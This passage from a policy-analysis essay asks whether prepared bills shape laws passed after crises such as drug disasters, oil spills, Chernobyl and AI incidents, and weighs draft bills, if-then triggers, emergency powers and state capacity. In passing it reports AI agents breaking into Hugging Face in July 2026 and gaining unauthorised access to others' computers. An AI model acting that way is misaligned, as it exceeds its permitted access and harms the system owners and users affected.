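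Such an attack would very probably open a problem window, but it is much less certain that the resulting law would regulate AI developers. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment with 513 people, who blamed an AI less than a human or a company for a decision that caused harm. Politicians might concentrate on the attacker and respond with longer prison sentences, more surveillance or controls on laboratory supplies. Developers could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without AI, and investigators might need months to find out whether that was true.

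Mass job loss would hardly be a focusing event, because unemployment usually rises over months and officials learn about it from statistics. The closest precedent is the rise in American drug prices in the 1950s. Higher prices harmed many people a little, and Kefauver held years of hearings on them, but Congress rejected his remedies for high prices. Job losses could still open a political window, because they would affect people who vote. The conflict over data centres in the 2026 elections shows how local economic complaints can bring AI into a campaign.

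Whether job losses open a window would also depend on the benefits that come with them. Social Europe reports a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that described firms adopting AI and varied the effects on jobs and profits. Support for strict regulation was highest when people lost jobs and firms gained no extra profit, and fell sharply when firms also created new jobs. The scenario affected respondents across the political spectrum, including radical-right voters. The firms were hypothetical, and nobody has yet seen how voters react to large job losses that they attribute to AI. If the losses are spread over several years while firms hire for other work, they may not open a window.

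## Whether prepared proposals decide what a surge produces

People who expect an AI accident to open a policy window often conclude that advocates should prepare for it. One of the strongest statements of this view is gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the first in a planned series of essays for advocates worried about AI. gabsherm argues that the content of legislation in a crisis depends "almost entirely" on existing proposals and relationships, and on people whom legislators already trust.

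A ready proposal could make a government more likely to act, let it act faster, or determine what it does. The table compares what existed before each event with what followed. A dash means none is known.

| Event | Ready beforehand | What followed | Added or dropped | Money, staff or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver's drug bill | Drug law after 87 days | Patent measures dropped; consent and animal tests added | More FDA staff, already planned; review of old drugs from 1966 |
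| Argo Merchant, 1976 | Oil spill compensation bill | No law | – | Old clean-up fund kept |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No safety bill; some agency plans | Agency rules, industry inspectors | Operator training and control room reforms added | 146 federal inspectors; research on severe accidents |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two sets of IAEA guidelines | Two treaties in five months | Joint planning dropped; binding force added | – |
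| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Oil spill compensation bill | Oil Pollution Act after 512 days | Pre-emption dropped; double hulls added | Fund of up to $1 billion per spill; federal research |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Leasing and research bills | No safety statute | Blowout rules added, but the bill failed | $1 billion for research from BP and Transocean |
| ChatGPT in the EU | AI Act, with weak draft rules for general-purpose models | AI Act with strong rules for them | Direct duties on developers added | AI Office with over 125 staff |
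| ChatGPT in the US and UK | A voluntary risk framework in progress | Executive order, since revoked; safety institutes | – | £100 million for the British taskforce |
| School deepfakes, 2023 | Older bills and state laws on intimate images | Take It Down Act after 19 months | AI images and a 48-hour deadline added | – |
| Setzer lawsuit, 2024 | No bill | California chatbot law after a year | Limits on reward techniques dropped | – |
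| Agent break-ins, 2026 | Draft audit bill; Senate bill from 2023 | No federal safety law by December | Duty of care added to Senate drafts | $100 million a year proposed, not appropriated |

### Likelihood, speed and content

A usable text already existed for eight of these events, and five of the eight led to a new safety law or treaty. Of the three events without a text, only the Setzer lawsuit led to one. The apparent link between readiness and action depends on debatable labels. For example, the sponsors of the Take It Down Act wrote their bill after the school cases. If those cases are counted as unready, the figures become four of seven with a text and two of four without, which are nearly the same rate.

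Oil spills offer a better comparison, because Congress had much the same bill ready each time. It failed to pass the bill after the *Argo Merchant* grounded and after the Mexican blowout of 1979, but passed a version after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so readiness can't explain why the third attempt succeeded.

Drafting seldom causes the delay, as the two large oil spills showed. The drug law of 1962 and the conventions of 1986 came much sooner after their events than the Oil Pollution Act did. All of them had existing texts to build on, but few people who could have stopped the drug law or the conventions still wanted to. A ready text probably saves some weeks of drafting, but little more unless earlier debate has already settled the main disputes.

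The evidence that prepared proposals shape the content of policy is stronger. Proof of efficacy, the oil spill fund, notification of nuclear accidents and the removal of images on request all came from earlier texts. In a 2004 study of aviation security, Birkland similarly concluded that many of the ideas adopted after September 11 were already "on the shelf", because the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and the crash of TWA flight 800 had led people to debate them.

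But Kefauver's patent measures were just as ready as his efficacy rule, and the Senate rejected them. The House's clause overriding state oil spill laws was as well prepared as its compensation fund, and negotiators dropped it. Preparation put these provisions in front of legislators, who then chose among them for other reasons. Legislators also added provisions that the prepared bill lacked, such as the double-hull requirement. In 1938, one such addition, proof of safety before sale, became one of the most important parts of the law.

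The examples in gabsherm's essay also vary in strength. One is the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed within weeks. It drew on a short plan the Treasury had prepared months earlier. The Treasury asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, but less than two weeks after the law passed, it decided to buy shares in the banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. The prepared plan helped get the money approved but did not settle how the government would first use it. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) cite several studies in which a government adopted a vague solution and somebody had to work out the details later, perhaps at another level of government.

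A better example is the 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. It drew heavily on the work of a federal commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. The law still came more than a year after the hack. In gabsherm's third example, the PATRIOT Act of 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became law within weeks of September 11. As gabsherm acknowledges, all three laws grew out of relationships inside government, so they provide little evidence about what outside advocates can achieve by preparing.

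Of the things a surge produces, research funding has been the least closely tied to prepared proposals. A bill on oil spill research was ready in 2010 but failed, and BP's pledge of research money didn't require legislation. The review of old drugs and much of the research after Three Mile Island served regulators that already had the power to act on the results.

### The selection problem

Historians usually start with a law and look for its origins. They nearly always find an earlier bill, because legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that prepared proposals decide what a surge produces, unless such bills were less common before surges that produced no law.

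Here is a hypothetical example with invented figures. Suppose that 95 percent of successful policy windows had a ready bill, and so did 90 percent of failed ones. Finding a ready bill then multiplies the odds of success by:

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Suppose that 20 of every 100 policy windows succeed, and that a ready bill existed in 19 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures. Windows with a ready bill then succeed 19 times in 91, or 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for all windows. Someone who studied only the successes would find a ready bill in 19 of the 20 and might well conclude that preparation was decisive.

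The same figures also give some support to preparing proposals, since only one of the nine windows without a ready bill (11 percent) succeeded. Lacking a bill could therefore be a serious handicap even if having one barely helps predict success. If so, it would make sense to prepare a usable draft and then spend most of one's effort on other obstacles.

A better study would follow every bill pending in one policy area before and after many events, and include places where no event occurred. Gun policy nearly allows this, since mass shootings occur in some American states and not others in a given year. A working paper described by ProMarket analyses votes on more than 15,000 firearm bills in all 50 states from 2011 to 2022 and estimates the positions of 14,585 legislators. Researchers could also record whether each bill existed before a shooting and how much of its text survived. They would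 have to decide in advance how similar two texts must be to count as the same proposal, because almost any law resembles something older.

Even with such data, it would be hard to tell whether ready bills cause action. Sponsors tend to prepare bills where they expect support, so states with ready bills may be the ones that would have acted anyway. Comparing states with similar legislatures, only some of which had a bill pending when a shooting occurred, would reduce this problem. For AI, a researcher could list the bills that exist in December 2026 and, before the new Congress meets, predict what will happen to each.

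### Other explanations

If bills are ready nearly everywhere, whether one passes may depend on the people who can block it. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Two Republican state representatives then helped advance a bill to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18 to 21. ProMarket reports that such breaks with the party remain rare. The proposal was simple, but the majority party did not want it, and the bill failed.

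Party control of the legislature can also determine the direction of a response. A 2020 study by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that a mass shooting led to 15 percent more firearm bills in the affected state over the next year. The number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75 percent in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, but the study found no significant effect on enacted laws where Democrats had control.

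Party control explains the oil bills less well. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency from 1977 to 1980, when the compensation bill failed, but only the House and Senate in 1990, when it passed. Veto points, the places in a political system where someone can block a proposal, are more useful here. The Senate was a veto point for any bill that overrode state laws.

In a 2009 article on crisis exploitation, the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe a contest between office-holders and their rivals over what a crisis means. Some deny that anything important has happened, some treat the crisis as a threat to policies they want to protect, and others use it to attack those policies or the people responsible for them. On this account, politicians take up a prepared proposal when it suits them, and a leader who gains from doing nothing will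 leave it alone. President Trump's description of AI catastrophe as a hoax fits the pattern of denial. Gorbachev used the Chernobyl disaster to call for a warning system, although the crisis could easily have been used against him.

The reorganisation of American emergency management after September 11 is a more worrying example. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the attacks revealed little wrong with emergency management, since responders in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. The FBI and the CIA stayed out, although they had much more to do with preventing attacks. FEMA was politically weaker than they were and less able to resist the move. Birkland judges that the emphasis on terrorism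 then left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

The solution was chosen for political reasons, but it had also been prepared in advance. Early in 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, a commission on national security had proposed a homeland security agency built around FEMA. The case therefore supports the claim that earlier proposals shape the content of later policy, but it undermines the assumption that a proposal will suit the problem just because it is ready.

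Another explanation is that proposals pass when organised industry, which would have to pay for them, can accept them. Kefauver lost the measures that threatened drug prices, large platforms supported the Take It Down Act, and California's law on AI developers passed only in a milder form that Anthropic endorsed. Companies can also prepare, and gabsherm concludes that industry has already done much of what safety advocates have not, citing more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. The number of lobbyists does not show what each of them wants. Industry also loses sometimes. Tanker owners boycotted American ports over unlimited liability but did not get what they wanted, and AI companies failed to keep binding duties out of the EU's AI Act.

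Preparation might also matter little because people can improvise. A law usually takes months to pass, and competent staff can draft a bill in less time. California's chatbot law, the RESTORE Act and the nuclear utilities' inspectorate all began after the events that prompted them.

Improvised measures have varied in quality, though. The 1962 rules on consent and animal tests were written in a hurry and left large gaps. The utilities did better, perhaps because they could hire people who had run similar organisations. Such experience is a form of preparation, even though it leaves no draft bill as evidence.

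### Explaining things afterwards

Critics of the multiple streams framework say it can't predict outcomes because it can be made to fit any of them afterwards. If a law passed, an analyst can say that a problem, a proposal and favourable politics came together, and if it failed, that one of the three was missing.

Reviews of the research give the charge some support. Michael Jones and co-authors examined 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon and found 311 that really applied his framework. About 88 percent of these were qualitative, only 39 stated clear hypotheses, and about a third discussed all five of the framework's main concepts. Cairney and Jones then looked closely at 41 studies and found that only three tested hypotheses. Most of the 41 came from a list that another leading scholar of the framework had compiled to show its promise.

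They blame a low "barrier to entry". A researcher can read Kingdon's book, or just a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a test. The result is many isolated cases that are hard to combine. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, share the concern and warn that Kingdon's many metaphors make it easy for scholars to use his terms inconsistently.

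Howlett's work on Canada found that policy windows following routine events such as elections were far more common than random ones, so an advocate might do better to plan around the political calendar than to wait for an accident. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found the same people defining the problem and working on solutions, which casts doubt on the idea that problems and solutions develop in separate streams. Zhu found that in China a proposal's technical infeasibility could contribute to policy change, whereas Kingdon thought proposals had to be technically feasible to survive.

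Defenders of the framework can reply that it now has explicit hypotheses, such as the one about agenda change that Zohlnhöfer and Herweg quote. This reply is fair only if researchers decide what makes the streams "ready" before they know the outcome. Knowing the outcome can also bias the labels in the table of events, because people look harder for earlier proposals when a law has passed.

### Ways to prepare for an AI incident

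A draft bill is the most obvious kind of preparation. gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive technical scrutiny, and wants advocates to show them to congressional staff well before a crisis. Staff often decide what goes into a bill, and members of Congress tend to trust people they know over outside experts. The history of the 2022 cyber law fits this emphasis on early contact better than the idea of writing a perfect text and holding it until a crisis.

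Drafts can go out of date, however, and AI changes unusually fast. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and equipment purchases, but a fixed cost threshold would still have missed a model that the bill's drafters might have wanted to cover. An older example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made largely obsolete.

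Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition. But the sponsors of SB 1047 had considered a more flexible definition and probably added the cost limit to reassure small companies. Precise limits help a bill pass because people can see that it won't apply to them. A draft that leaves such decisions to an agency may stay useful for longer but win less support.

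An "if-then" commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law might require stricter security for any model that can find and exploit serious software weaknesses without human help. Legislators would bargain before the condition was met, so nobody would need to assemble a majority during a crisis. The 1986 convention on early notification worked in a similar way.

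Whether a prepared proposal works depends largely on the condition that triggers it. Someone has to measure whether the condition has been met, and the company with the best information may have the most to lose by reporting that its model has met it. If the condition is vague, people may argue over whether it has been met when they need to act, but an exact condition may not cover the danger that appears. The break-ins of July 2026, for example, would have met a condition about unauthorised access to other people's computers, but not one that required many deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

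Emergency powers leave more to judgement, since they let an official decide what the situation calls for. The drug law of 1962 allowed the government to suspend a drug that posed an imminent hazard, and several of the 2026 AI bills contained a power to stop a dangerous model. An official can use such a power quickly, even in events that nobody foresaw. But the official may not believe in the danger, or may use the power against a company for other reasons. Delay also makes the power harder to use, because once hospitals, banks and government offices rely on a system, switching it off causes another emergency.

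Winter and Bullock would first put much of the effort into government capacity, a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they need to regulate competently later. Developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to a federal agency. Independent auditors would check whether companies followed their own plans. Government experts would test models, and employees could report serious dangers to an agency without losing their jobs, even if no law had been broken. In California, SB 53's new protections for disclosures about catastrophic risk cover only employees who assess or manage such risks.

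Winter and Bullock argue that detailed rules written today are likely to be wrong, because nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will do. But a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late, they argue, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. They also consider the burden on companies tiny. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

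Past accidents give this some support, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Interior Department could both make reforms that Congress had not passed. The American centre that tests AI models had no comparable powers when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this. They say even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worthwhile if it had a 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in centuries. But stakes that large could justify almost anything, including the strict precautionary rules they reject. They can answer that strict rules might also forfeit enormous benefits, but then their conclusion depends on weighing benefits against risks, which they admit nobody can do with confidence. People who already think the danger is close will also doubt that a government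 should use its best opportunity to gain monitoring powers. Capacity is also easier to remove than Winter and Bullock allow. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the proposed reporting rule never took effect.

Communication plans take fewer resources than any of these. gabsherm wants advocates to circulate a clear definition of the problem before a crisis, so that industry or hurried journalists do not supply the first one. Some AI safety advocates also propose a schedule for the first 72 hours that sets out who explains the event to the public, who briefs politicians and which policy they should ask for. Explaining the event that quickly could be hard. The public did not learn whose agents were responsible for the July break-in until five days after the first announcement, so any confident explanation within 72 hours would have been a guess.

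Opponents can prepare as well. Poliquin, who co-wrote the study of gun laws, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates to be better informed after each new shooting and readier to promote specific policies. According to the same article, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing gun restrictions. Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, companies that favour open models had presented it as a reason to support such models. If both sides have drafts, allies and messages ready, an event may speed up the debate without getting a law passed any sooner.

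Speed can also do harm when one side wins. Congress could correct some of the mistakes it made after September 11. It had taken preparedness work away from FEMA and returned it in 2006, but only after Hurricane Katrina had overwhelmed the new arrangements. Congress put expiry dates, the usual safeguard against hasty law, on many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, but made most of those powers permanent in 2006. By then, government agencies had used them for more than four years and had become an organised group with an interest in keeping them.
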